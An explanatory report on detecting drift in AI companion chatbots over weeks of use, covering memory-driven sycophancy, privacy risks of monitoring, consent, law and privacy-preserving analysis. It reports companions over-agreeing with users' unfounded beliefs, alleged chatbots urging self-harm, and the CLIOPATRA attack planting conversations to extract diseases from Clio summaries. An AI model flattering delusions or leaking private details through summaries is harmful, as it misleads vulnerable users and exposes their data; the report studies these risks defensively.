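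Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + 0.95 × Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

p(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b).

P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the user's next turn falls in situation s′ after reply a in situation s, which the researchers estimated from counts in the transcripts. V(s′) is the value of situation s′, calculated from the Q scores of the replies available there. The sum in the second line runs over all seven reply types *b*. The computer adjusts the scores R until the resulting probabilities match the replies in the data. A penalty on extreme scores pulls categories with few replies towards equal probabilities.

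The scores only summarise behaviour, and nobody can infer the company's training goals from them. In conversations not used for fitting, the method predicted replies about as well as smoothed counts (counts adjusted so that no reply type has zero probability). It did better in the sparsest category, which had only 32 turns to learn from, but an operator with millions of turns could simply use counts.

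A model that was also given the chatbot's previous reply type predicted the next type correctly 5 to 18 percentage points more often. Replies therefore depend on more of the conversation than the user's last message, and the five situations cannot capture this dependence.

When users expressed internal distress, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 points) or Replika (by 30 points). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions.

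Chu and colleagues looked for change over time by fitting the policy separately to each of the four weeks and repeating this on 1,000 resampled sets of conversations. They then fitted a straight line to the weekly probabilities for each of the 35 pairs of situation and reply. After correction for multiple comparisons, three pairs showed a trend. Follow-up questions became rarer in response to external distress (a slope of −0.065 per week) and internal distress (−0.083). Replies with pushback, boundaries or referrals became more common in response to internal distress (+0.037).

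These slopes are large, adding up to a fall from the first week to the fourth of about 20 points in follow-up questions on external distress and 25 points on internal distress. But all three slopes are only just statistically significant, so the researchers also fitted trends to each user's own weekly counts.

| Follow-up questions in reply to | Estimated policy, points per week | Direct counts, points per week |
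|---|---|---|
| External distress | −6.5 (p = 0.047) | −9.3 (p < 0.001) |
| Internal distress | −8.3 (p = 0.035) | −5.6 (p = 0.11) |
| Request for help | −2.3 (p = 0.08) | −2.8 (p = 0.016) |
| Significant belief | −2.2 (p = 0.68) | −12.8 (p = 0.08) |

All eight slopes are negative. The fall after external distress is the best supported, since it appears with both methods. The fall after internal distress is plausible but less certain, because it is based on far fewer turns. Agreement with beliefs showed no detectable trend (a rise of 2.4 points a week, p = 0.66). Because there were so few belief turns and the grader misses most agreement, this result is only weak evidence about whether companions become more agreeable with time.

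Challenging a user is very different from ending the subject, so a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, relabelled the turns in the mixed category in finer detail. The category grew from 0.97% of GPT-4.1's turns in the first week to 2.50% in the fourth. Boundary-setting made up 55% of the growth, referral to outside help 37%, and pushback only 8%. However, the first week contained only 21 turns in this category, and pushback's share rose to 23% when the researchers pooled the early and late weeks.

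### Whether the users had changed instead

The trends could also come from traffic change. Chu and colleagues tested for this in three ways.

They first compared the mix of situations across the weeks and found no detectable shift (p = 0.58), and no single situation became significantly more or less common. They then standardised each week's replies to the first week's mix. Across all situations, the share of follow-up questions fell by 6.3 points after this adjustment, compared with 6.2 points in the raw data. The same adjustment left 97% of the rise in the mixed category. Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled all the GPT-4.1 conversations without seeing the first labels. It found more turns with pushback, boundaries or referrals, as expected given how many the first grader had missed, and the share of these turns again rose every week, from 2.9% to 6.0%.

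These checks make a change in the broad mix of situations an unlikely explanation, but they cannot rule out a change within a situation, such as a user moving from a bad day at work to a fear of losing the job. The researchers could measure one such change: among turns labelled as not vulnerable, the share with some hint of vulnerability rose from 3.0% to 4.3%. They argue that this would, if anything, make the fall in follow-up questions look smaller than it was.

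The change in behaviour could have other explanations. If each person was supposed to have one conversation a week, only 386 of a possible 440 took place, so some people missed weeks, and those who kept coming may have differed from those who didn't. If everybody started at about the same time, the fourth week of the relationship was also the fourth week of the study, and a change in the hosted service during that month would look the same as an effect of the relationship's length. A second group starting a month later would have made it possible to tell the two apart.

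The participants were also recruited for a study and talked with a plain chatbot they had not chosen. *How AI Companionship Develops* reports that by the third week their perceptions of it had moved towards their perceptions of their own companions, which makes the setting somewhat more realistic. But they talked with it only once a week, while someone who opens Replika several times a day could reach a fourth conversation before the evening.

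The differences between kinds of user are more tentative. When users at high psychological risk described external distress, GPT-4.1 asked follow-up questions 27 points less often than it did with other users. When they described internal distress, Replika asked follow-up questions 26 points more often than it did with other users, but that result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 518 such differences the team tested, only five remained significant under its strictest correction, and all five concerned the subject of the conversation rather than the user's psychology or attachment.

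### What memory contributes

Chu and colleagues interpret the decline in questions as a gradual withdrawal from distressed users, and they cite research suggesting that questions help people think a problem through instead of dwelling on it. But the decline could also be harmless, because a companion that remembers the user's difficult manager from last week has less to ask about. The study had no group without memory, so its results can't show whether the stored notes caused the change. Experiments that switch memory on and off can test this, though most of them measure agreement rather than questions.

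In a two-week study of American students, Jain and colleagues showed that memory profiles can make a model more agreeable. They also tested the raw conversations behind those profiles, asking for advice on ten personal conflicts in which online readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. A reply counted as over-agreement if it gave no hint that the person was in the wrong.

| Model | Over-agreement without context | Change with the full conversation | Change with a memory profile |
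|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

For the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the tens of thousands of words it came from. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalise that accompanied the profile may matter more than the information about the user. If so, a companion's agreeableness could jump when the memory feature is first switched on and then level off, rather than grow steadily as the companion stores more notes. In a model like GPT 5.1, it might not change at all.

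*PersistBench* reran its 200 sycophancy cases on five models with the memories deleted. Sycophancy fell substantially in all five, but the grader still marked about 30% of replies as sycophantic. Some of these judgements may be wrong, because the grader could see the memories even when the model could not, and may have penalised replies for matching a belief that the model had never seen.

A stored belief can also affect a reply when the user has not mentioned it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests for cases where a belief, preference or decision from an earlier conversation resurfaces in a task where it does not apply, or where facts or newer information are needed instead. Suppose the woman asks her companion whether to accept a colleague's lunch invitation. If it has a note that her colleagues want her dismissed, it may advise her to be careful. Her message expresses no unfounded belief, so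 a grader given only the message would not count the exchange. The operator therefore has to record which notes the companion retrieved and treat them as part of the situation.

Memory may also change the user's side of the conversation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. The chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions in one group, a profile from a questionnaire in another, and no personal information in a third.

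Most of the changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Neither kind of personalisation detectably affected these trends. An operator that gave everyone a new memory feature and saw closeness rise over the following week could easily mistake the effect of repeated use for an effect of the feature.

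Personalisation appeared to affect how much people disclosed. The number of personal disclosures in their messages averaged about three, and rose by 0.16 per session without personalisation and by 0.25 with memory. This analysis was exploratory, and people in the memory group did not report sharing more. If the effect is real, a companion with memory gradually receives more personal material than one without it, so the messages it receives change as the relationship goes on, even when the same people stay. The trial did not measure how the chatbot's replies changed.

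In the first session, people in the memory group were already less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the group without personalisation, although the memory was still empty. The groups differed only in that the memory group's system prompt included instructions for personalising replies, which supports Jain and colleagues' suspicion about instructions. To isolate the effect of memory, an operator should give both groups those instructions and only one group the notes.

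### Comparing users at equal tenure

Follow-up questions on internal distress may have fallen by eight points a week in Chu and colleagues' study. At that rate, two groups whose average tenure differs by one week will differ by eight points even if they use the same version. Many updates that an operator would want to detect have smaller effects. Comparisons of versions should therefore match first-week users with first-week users and fourth-week users with fourth-week users.

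In an invented example, an operator randomly assigns new users to an old or a new version of a companion and measures how often each version asks a follow-up question when the user is distressed. The operator should also report the results for each week separately.

| Week of use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 50% | 47% | 44% | 41% |
| New version | 50% | 42% | 34% | 26% |

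A test that ended after a week would find no difference. An average over the four weeks would show a gap of 7.5 points, half the size of the gap in the fourth week. The quantity to watch is the change in the gap as tenure grows:

(26 − 50) − (41 − 50) = −15 points.

If the gap were already 15 points in the first week and stayed there, it would more likely come from the model or the system prompt. A widening gap suggests that the cause is memory, or users and the companion adapting to each other. The weekly figures should come from people who were active in all four weeks, with a separate figure for those who left.

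Calendar weeks are a crude measure of how far a relationship has developed. After the same number of weeks, one user may have had four conversations and another four hundred, so their companions will hold very different amounts of memory. It makes sense to plot replies against the number of past conversations or stored notes as well as weeks, and to follow each person over time so that differences between heavy and light users do not distort the result.

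Replay can then help to find the cause. The operator takes messages from a user's sixth month and has the same model answer them three times: with the current notes, with the notes from the end of the first week, and with no notes. Each time, the operator keeps the instructions about personalisation and removes the earlier turns of the current conversation. If the replies differ, the notes are responsible. To see what the current conversation adds, the operator restores its earlier turns and keeps the notes fixed.

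Very little is known about what such a comparison would find in an established relationship, because the published data stop after four weeks. A fall of eight percentage points a week cannot last, since a rate that starts at 50% would reach zero in less than seven weeks.

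## What the monitoring exposes, and what users and the law can demand

An operator has to follow the same people for months to compare replies at equal tenure, and much of what those people write is very private. When the company behind Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, 40 state attorneys general filed a notice about the data it holds. According to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026), the data includes chats, stated and inferred ages, disclosures about emotions and health, and patterns of use. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions private conversations about users' mental health, relationships and emotional struggles.

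A companion service may store most of this even if nobody looks for drift. Cohort monitoring adds labels and links them to an account over time. The invented record below is for the woman who believes her colleagues are plotting against her.

| Entry in the record | Why a comparison needs it | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in March, now in her ninth month | To match users by tenure | How long she has relied on the companion |
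| Persona: girlfriend | To separate persona settings from updates | Her sexual orientation |
| Note retrieved: colleagues want her dismissed | To count memory as part of the situation | Her suspicions about people she works with |
| Unfounded belief: 14 turns this month | To calculate how often the companion agrees | A possible psychiatric symptom |
| Attachment: high, rising since June | To see whether an update affects some users more | A dependence she may not have noticed |

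Someone with only the chats would have to read for hours to learn all this, but with the labels, one database query finds every user labelled as increasingly attached. Some of the labels will also be wrong, and a wrong label can stay on an account for years. In the earlier example, nearly half of the users the grader flagged for heightened attachment did not show it.

In Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), Italy's data protection authority reports that Replika's owner, Luka, described a more limited use of chats. Luka said that to improve its model it used only users' reactions to replies, their ratings of conversations and short snippets for context. It said it removed names and contact details and shuffled the snippets so that nobody could link them to a person. That protects users, but it would also prevent much of the analysis described so far, because an analyst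 could not follow a user from the first week to the sixth month or tell whether one person wrote a quarter of the turns.

### Who might see or use the records

The operator's own staff are the people most likely to read users' conversations, because they have to check the grader's work. They mostly check the conversations it has flagged, which are more intimate than average.

Outsiders can steal the records. In September 2024, a breach at Muah.AI, an "AI girlfriend" website, exposed 1.9 million email addresses along with prompts users had written to generate images, according to the notification service Have I Been Pwned. Many of the prompts were sexual. A stolen table of vulnerability labels could be worse, because a blackmailer would not have to search the chats for the most damaging material.

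Courts can also order companies to keep or hand over users' chats. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. In November the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who had no part in the dispute. An operator that promises to delete its monitoring records after 30 days could therefore later be ordered to keep them.

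A change of owner can undo other promises. UNIAN's *Збанкрутілий ШІ-стартап виставив на торги особисті чати 21 млн користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Gizmodo and the Wall Street Journal, describes the planned sale of Character.AI's platform and the conversations of more than 21 million users, over 2 million of them minors. The only known bidder was a firm registered in Delaware the day before the main buyer was selected. Its contract would let it resell the conversations to anyone and ignore requests to delete them. Forty-two attorneys general want to stop the transfer, or at least remove children's profiles and private conversations from it. Disney's separate offer for a licence to the company's intellectual property reportedly includes no chats.

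Even a published statistic can expose someone if the cohort is small. Suppose an operator reports that 12 of 40 users showed signs of distress, and a day later that 13 of 41 did. Anyone who knows who joined in between, and that nothing else changed, can infer that the new member showed signs of distress. Combining several characteristics, such as country, age, persona and month of joining, quickly produces groups this small.

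The operator itself may be tempted to use a label for loneliness for more than checking whether an update treats lonely people worse. It could also use the label to choose whom to send marketing messages, or to train a model on which replies keep lonely people talking. The attorneys general say that Character.AI used its data for personalisation and monetisation as well as for analytics and age checks. They do not say that it targeted vulnerable people, but a company could use such labels to do so.

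### The case for looking, and the case against

Users can also be harmed when a company fails to monitor its chatbots. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* describes an unredacted version of a lawsuit against Character.AI, which Kentucky's attorney general released in October 2026. According to the filing, a user wrote to the company's help centre in March 2025 that a chatbot had become aggressive and told the user to jump off a bridge. Other chatbots allegedly advised users to starve or cut themselves. The lawsuit describes the service as an "ill-planned, uncontrolled experiment" on Kentucky's children and residents.

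These are allegations, and it is unclear how the cited chats came about. But the email illustrates why a company cannot tell from one complaint whether a single character went wrong once or an update made thousands of characters more hostile. It would have to compare many conversations from before and after the update. An operator that stores every chat but analyses none leaves its users exposed to thieves, courts and buyers without protecting them from its own product.

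People confide less when they think somebody is listening. In *It's Only a Computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had people talk with an on-screen virtual interviewer. Some believed it was automated, and others believed a person was controlling it. Those who thought it was automated reported less fear of disclosing personal things and showed their sadness more openly. Many people may value a companion because they feel nobody is listening, so a notice that staff sometimes read conversations could make it less valuable to them.

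Announcing the monitoring could distort the measurements. If an operator announces it in the same week as an update, users may stop mentioning their most troubling beliefs, and the operator could mistake this change for an effect of the update. The operator can reduce this problem by announcing the monitoring well before the baseline period begins. Secret monitoring would avoid the distortion, but it would deceive users about who reads their most private messages.

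No published survey seems to have asked companion users how they feel about an operator grading their conversations to look for drift. The nearest evidence comes from the study by Viranda and colleagues, in which 80 older adults tried a voice care assistant and rated their comfort with different uses of their data from 1 to 7. On average, they were most comfortable with the assistant using it to personalise its support (5.50), less so with sharing it with clinicians (5.28), and least with sharing it with family or others who help care for them (5.05). Among types of data, they were most comfortable with the use of basic demographic facts (5.89), while recollections of their past (4.59) and voice recordings (4.90) were among those they were least comfortable with.

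The differences between recipients are small, and participants answered the questions about people on the second day and those about the assistant on the third, when they knew the assistant better. The questions also did not cover the company's staff. Still, the results suggest that agreeing to let a companion remember something is not the same as agreeing to let other people see it. Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions that users can change later. Many services now rely on one set of terms that few people read, but a companion operator could likewise ask separately about memory, monitoring for drift and live experiments.

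Separate permissions can bias the analysis, because people who agree to monitoring may differ from those who refuse, much as the ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data may differ from those who do not. If lonelier people refuse more often, the operator will learn least about the users it has most reason to worry about. It can partly check for this by comparing the two groups on facts it already holds for billing or security, such as tenure and country. Accepting some bias seems better than closely monitoring people who have refused.

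Both arguments depend on how much data the operator collects. Estimating how often a companion agrees with unfounded beliefs may need only a few thousand conversation turns per version in which users state beliefs. The case for monitoring supports collecting that sample much better than it supports keeping a permanent psychological profile of every user. Technical protections can further reduce what the monitoring exposes.

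### Experiments on someone's companion

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some negative posts from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, as Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (2014).

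The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal that published the study printed an expression of concern. The journal said Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules for research on human subjects. Companion operators in the United States are mostly in the same position, and can run tests like Chai's without asking an ethics board.

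Defenders of such tests point out that companies change their products anyway. If a company may give a new version to everyone at once, they argue, it seems odd to object when it gives that version to half of its users and checks for harm. But *Objecting to Experiments That Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, in which people often disapproved of a random comparison between two policies even when they would have accepted either policy for everybody.

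The defence is a good one for ordinary updates. A longer test of the flattering GPT-4o update, with the right measure, would have exposed far fewer people to it. But the defence assumes that the company could properly give either version to everyone without asking, which is sometimes doubtful with companions. De Freitas and colleagues found that people expect to mourn a companion that turns cold, so an operator that made companions colder to study the effect on attached users would be inflicting a loss on some of them. Deliberately making a companion clingier raises the same objection, even though the users in that group might enjoy it.

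A reasonable rule is to ask for more explicit consent the more users could lose. For a minor change in wording, it may be enough to tell users that the service runs tests and give them an easy way to opt out. Before a test that changes a companion's personality, removes part of the relationship or is meant to alter attachment, the operator should ask each person for consent and exclude minors and people in crisis. It can describe the possible changes without saying who will get which version. It should also keep the old version and the user's settings so that anyone unhappy with the change can return to the old companion.

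An operator can ask users for consent first and still make a valid comparison by assigning the volunteers to groups at random. The result then describes only volunteers, who may be less attached to their companions than the users who refuse.

A holdback group raises the opposite question, whether an operator may withhold a change from someone. Attached users often want to keep the old version, so apart from urgent safety fixes, the harder problem comes when the holdback group ends. A user who has kept the same companion for another year may be more attached to it than before, and loses it after everyone else has adjusted to the change. An operator should decide how the group will end before starting it, and tell its members the plan.

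China goes further than the United States here. Its rules for companion services, covered below, require operators to have an ethics review system. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also describes separate measures, issued in March 2026, that require expert review of some high-risk work affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health. A randomised test of a more emotionally engaging companion could plausibly fall under these measures.

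### What the law requires and restricts

Most laws that apply to companions address dangerous states in users, and few cover changes in the companion's own behaviour. The table shows the legal position in December 2026.

| | Must operators watch for users at risk? | Must they measure changes in replies? | Main limits on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | No | No | Strict conditions for data on health and sex life, limits on reuse and on quantity |
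| California: SB 243 | Yes, for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | No | No personal information in the yearly report |
| New York: companion law | Yes, for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | No | None in the detection rule |
| US: FTC orders of 2025 | No, but seven companies must describe their monitoring | No | None |
| China: rules on human-like AI | Yes, for extreme emotions, dependence and threats to life | Partly | Consent for sharing chats and for training on sensitive ones |

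#### Europe and the Replika decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits monitoring under certain conditions. Article 9 prohibits processing data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation unless one of ten exceptions applies. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this prohibition also covers data that reveal these things indirectly. A grader's guess that a user is delusional or gay therefore probably needs the same protection as the user's own statement.

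The exception most available to a companion company is explicit consent for a specified purpose. Luka told the Italian authority that users share sensitive facts with Replika spontaneously, and that this amounts to explicit consent. This is a weak basis for monitoring, because the woman with the suspicious colleagues did not agree to let the company label her beliefs and track them for a year just by telling her companion about her colleagues.

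The authority fined Luka €5 million in April 2025, and Luka has appealed. EDPB's *AI*, a notice from the board of Europe's data protection authorities, lists breaches of the rules on legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and data protection by design. It lists no breach of Article 9, so the fine does not settle whether Luka's argument about consent is right. The investigation arose from concerns about Replika's privacy policy, legal basis and lack of age checks, and did not concern monitoring for drift. Garante privacy's *AI*, the authority's press release, announces a new inquiry into how the company trained its model.

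The same authority has encouraged one kind of monitoring. In June 2023 it told Luka to plan a way of keeping minors out, possibly using language analysis. Luka replied that its system makes users confirm their age again when they say they are under 18. The software therefore has to examine what every user writes in order to comply with a rule that protects children.

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5 of the GDPR also applies to drift monitoring. A company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Statistical work counts as compatible if the company has suitable safeguards, and the recitals add that nobody should use the results to support decisions about a particular person. This covers comparing cohorts, but not using the same labels to choose which lonely users should receive a special offer. The exception for statistics does not by itself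 lift the prohibition in Article 9, so the company would still need explicit consent or another Article 9 exception.

Under data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. An operator that needs only a few thousand belief turns will struggle to justify labelling every conversation, though detecting a rare behaviour may require far more. The sample-size calculation is therefore useful legal evidence of how much data the operator needs.

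European users can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, including labels attached to their account. They can also ask it to correct or delete that data, and they must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. These rights apply to the monitoring records only while the operator can connect those records to a person.

#### California, New York and the FTC

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) requires limited monitoring. The law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship, so it may also cover general-purpose chatbots. An operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, it must also report each year its protocols and the number of referrals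 it issued. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but does not name any.

Readers will learn little about drift from the number of referrals. Suppose users send 1,000 messages that express suicidal thoughts in a year and the system detects 80% of them, which produces 800 referrals. If the next report lists 960 referrals, users may have sent 1,200 such messages, or the system may have detected 96% of 1,000. Readers also can't tell from the figure what else the companion wrote. The law allows the report to contain only the listed information, so an operator would have to publish the missing context, such as the number of users, elsewhere.

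An earlier draft of the law would have been more useful. According to a California Legislature analysis, operators would have had to count how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide with a user, which measures the companion's behaviour. A California Assembly analysis describes regular audits by an independent third party, with a published summary. The final law includes neither duty. Users still have one strong remedy, since anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

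New York requires operators to detect self-harm risk but not to report on it. Under New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a companion must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and for referring the user to a crisis service. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law does not define an "expression" of self-harm. Two operators could therefore use very different thresholds and both believe they comply. The law took effect on 5 November 2025 and carries penalties of up to $15,000 a day (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*).

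In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor harm to children and teenagers before and after releasing a chatbot. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Luka or Chai. They are part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose, and they do not require or restrict monitoring of users.

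The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from this companion study. In autumn 2026 it confirmed a separate investigation of AI companies, following reports of AI systems exceeding their instructions. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) describes the investigation, and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) covers the demands for information that came next.

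#### China

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, presents them as a way to curb emotional dependency on companions. The rules apply to services that offer continuing emotional interaction to the public in China, and Latham & Watkins considers them unlikely to reach providers based abroad.

Of the laws compared here, these rules come closest to requiring operators to look for drift. Article 10, in the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), makes operators responsible for safety from launch through upgrades to closure. They must strengthen safety monitoring, promptly find and correct systematic errors, and keep logs. A rise in agreement with unfounded beliefs after an update could well count as a systematic error, although the rules do not define the term.

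They also require operators to watch individual users closely. An operator that notices extreme emotions must have the companion respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If it finds a clear threat to the user's life, it must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. A false flag under this rule could send that person an alarm about a user's private conversation, or even the conversation itself, whereas a false flag in a cohort comparison adds a little noise to a percentage. The operator therefore needs a much more reliable grader for interventions than for statistics.

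Operators may not set out to make users dependent or to control them psychologically, which would rule out using vulnerability labels for that purpose. They need consent to pass chats to third parties, unless another law provides otherwise, so an outside auditor could not get the logs simply by asking. Operators also need separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information in chats, and this probably applies to training their own grader too. Users can copy and delete their chat history.

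Operators must submit a safety assessment to the provincial authorities when they launch a service or add related features, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. The assessment has to cover the number and ages of users, how long they spend on the service, how crises are handled and the complaints received. It does not explicitly have to compare the companion's replies before and after a change. Authorities can fine operators who break the rules up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where people come to harm, and can order a service to stop.

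## Comparing cohorts while exposing less

To find out whether an update has made a companion more agreeable, an operator needs four numbers: for each version, how many of users' unfounded beliefs the companion agreed with and how many it did not. Several protections, listed from weakest to strongest, let an operator obtain these numbers while exposing less of users' conversations.

| Protection | What analysts receive | What can still leak | Cost to drift detection |
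|---|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers | Conversations without names or account details | Anything in the story that identifies the user | Analysts cannot follow a user over time |
| Automated grading | Labels or short summaries of each conversation | Sensitive labels, and details left in summaries | Grading errors are harder to notice |
| Minimum group sizes | Exact totals for larger groups | Facts about one person, by subtracting totals | Small cohorts and rare behaviours disappear |
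| Grading on the device, with secure aggregation | Only the sum of many users' labels | Facts about one person, by subtracting totals | Weaker graders, and no regrading of old conversations |
| Differential privacy | Totals with random noise added | A strictly limited amount about anyone | Noise drowns small counts |

The protections cover different risks, so an operator will usually combine them. Differential privacy, for example, limits what a published figure reveals but does not stop staff from reading the logs.

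### Removing names and automating the grading

The simplest protection is to delete names, contact details and account numbers, then let analysts work with the remaining text. OpenAI did this automatically before it replayed ChatGPT conversations. This method works poorly when other details in a conversation identify the user. If the woman who believes her colleagues are plotting against her mentions that she is one of three vets in a small town, her neighbours could recognise her.

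Removing account numbers also stops analysts from following a user over time, as with Replika's shuffled snippets. The operator can avoid this by replacing each number with a random code. But the code links everything a user wrote, and the user becomes easier to recognise as the text grows.

With automated grading, a model reads the conversations and analysts see only its labels. Somebody still has to check the grader against human judgement. An operator can ask volunteers to donate conversations for this, so that staff do not have to read conversations from users who never agreed to it. Volunteers may hold back their most troubling chats, though, and the grader may be less accurate on those.

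### How Clio works

The best-documented system for studying chatbot use without reading the chats is Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it turns conversations with Claude, a general-purpose chatbot, into descriptions of broad patterns.

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
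2. Software converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups conversations with similar numbers into clusters.
3. The system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model, the auditor, checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that reveals private information.

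Tamkin and colleagues had the auditor rate 5,000 conversations at several stages of processing. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries, but in none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor rated 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. To measure Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 chats on known topics, and Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20. Its accuracy was 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

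Those accuracy figures concern what people talked about. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the original tests did not cover questions about the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, the ones that matter for a companion. It also says the descriptions tend to exaggerate problems, so ordinary agreement may be described as "uncritical sycophancy". A model required to name a fault in every conversation will name one even where there is none, so questions about faults need an option such as "nothing notable".

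Clusters are a poor measure of drift, because two runs on the same data produce different groupings. A cluster of users with suspicious beliefs might grow between May and June only because the software drew the boundaries differently. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and clusters for learning what each category contains. Each conversation also goes into a single cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics, and long conversations with a companion probably change topic more than most.

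Clio cannot find rare behaviours, such as one extreme case of misuse. Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic runs it without the minimum sizes or the auditor for safety investigations, and that a few authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. A companion operator looking for users in crisis may want a similar exception. It should keep those runs separate from its drift statistics so that it can keep its promise of anonymity.

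### An attack on the summaries

Clio's protections rely on models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested how reliable that is on the researchers' own copy of Clio, using real public chats mixed with invented medical ones. The simulated attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, planted conversations in the data, and tried to learn the target's disease from the published descriptions.

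With Claude models running the system, the attack found the right disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. Much of the leakage began in the first step, where the small Claude model left the disease in 49% of its summaries. In a set of 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms could expose only about 2% of targets, but every disease the attack named was correct. Across all the models tested, the auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions that gave away a disease.

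Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It reveals a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the study would run or what the researchers were asking. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from published clusters. The team identified no users, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance, and that an audit should assume a stronger attacker.

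An attacker could plan against a drift monitor more easily, since it runs the same queries on a regular schedule. But the monitor mainly needs counts in fixed categories rather than written descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues accept that fixed labels leave much less room for extracting secrets, though planted conversations could still push a small group over the minimum size. An operator can therefore publish counts and keep any written summaries under tighter control.

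### Why a minimum group size is not enough

Exact totals can reveal people whom a minimum group size was meant to hide. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. The operator has suppressed the third category, high frustration, but anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy breach unless it leads to an identifiable person or small group, which could happen more easily in small cohorts of companion users.

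Minimum sizes can also create false drift. If an operator hides counts below 50, and the number of users whose companion encouraged a delusion rises from 45 to 55, the chart goes from blank to 55 and a reader might think the behaviour is new. The operator can write "fewer than 50" in place of the blank, and choose categories broad enough to stay above the limit before and after an update. But broad categories hide differences between the users in them, and the smallest cohorts may include the users most at risk.

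Following people over time makes it harder to limit what a comparison exposes. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study, and says it would reconsider its assumptions about attackers if it ran several studies on one sample or tracked changes over a longer period. Comparing users by tenure requires that kind of tracking.

### Adding up labels that nobody can see

Secure aggregation lets an operator learn the total of users' labels without receiving anybody's individual label. Each user's phone runs the grader and produces, say, a 1 if the companion agreed with an unfounded belief that week and a 0 if it did not. In a much simplified version, three phones have the labels 1, 0 and 1. They add the secret numbers 47, 12 and 80, and send the server 48, 12 and 81, which sum to 141. If the server is given only the sum of the secret numbers, 139, it can subtract that from 141 to find that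 two companions agreed, but it cannot determine which two.

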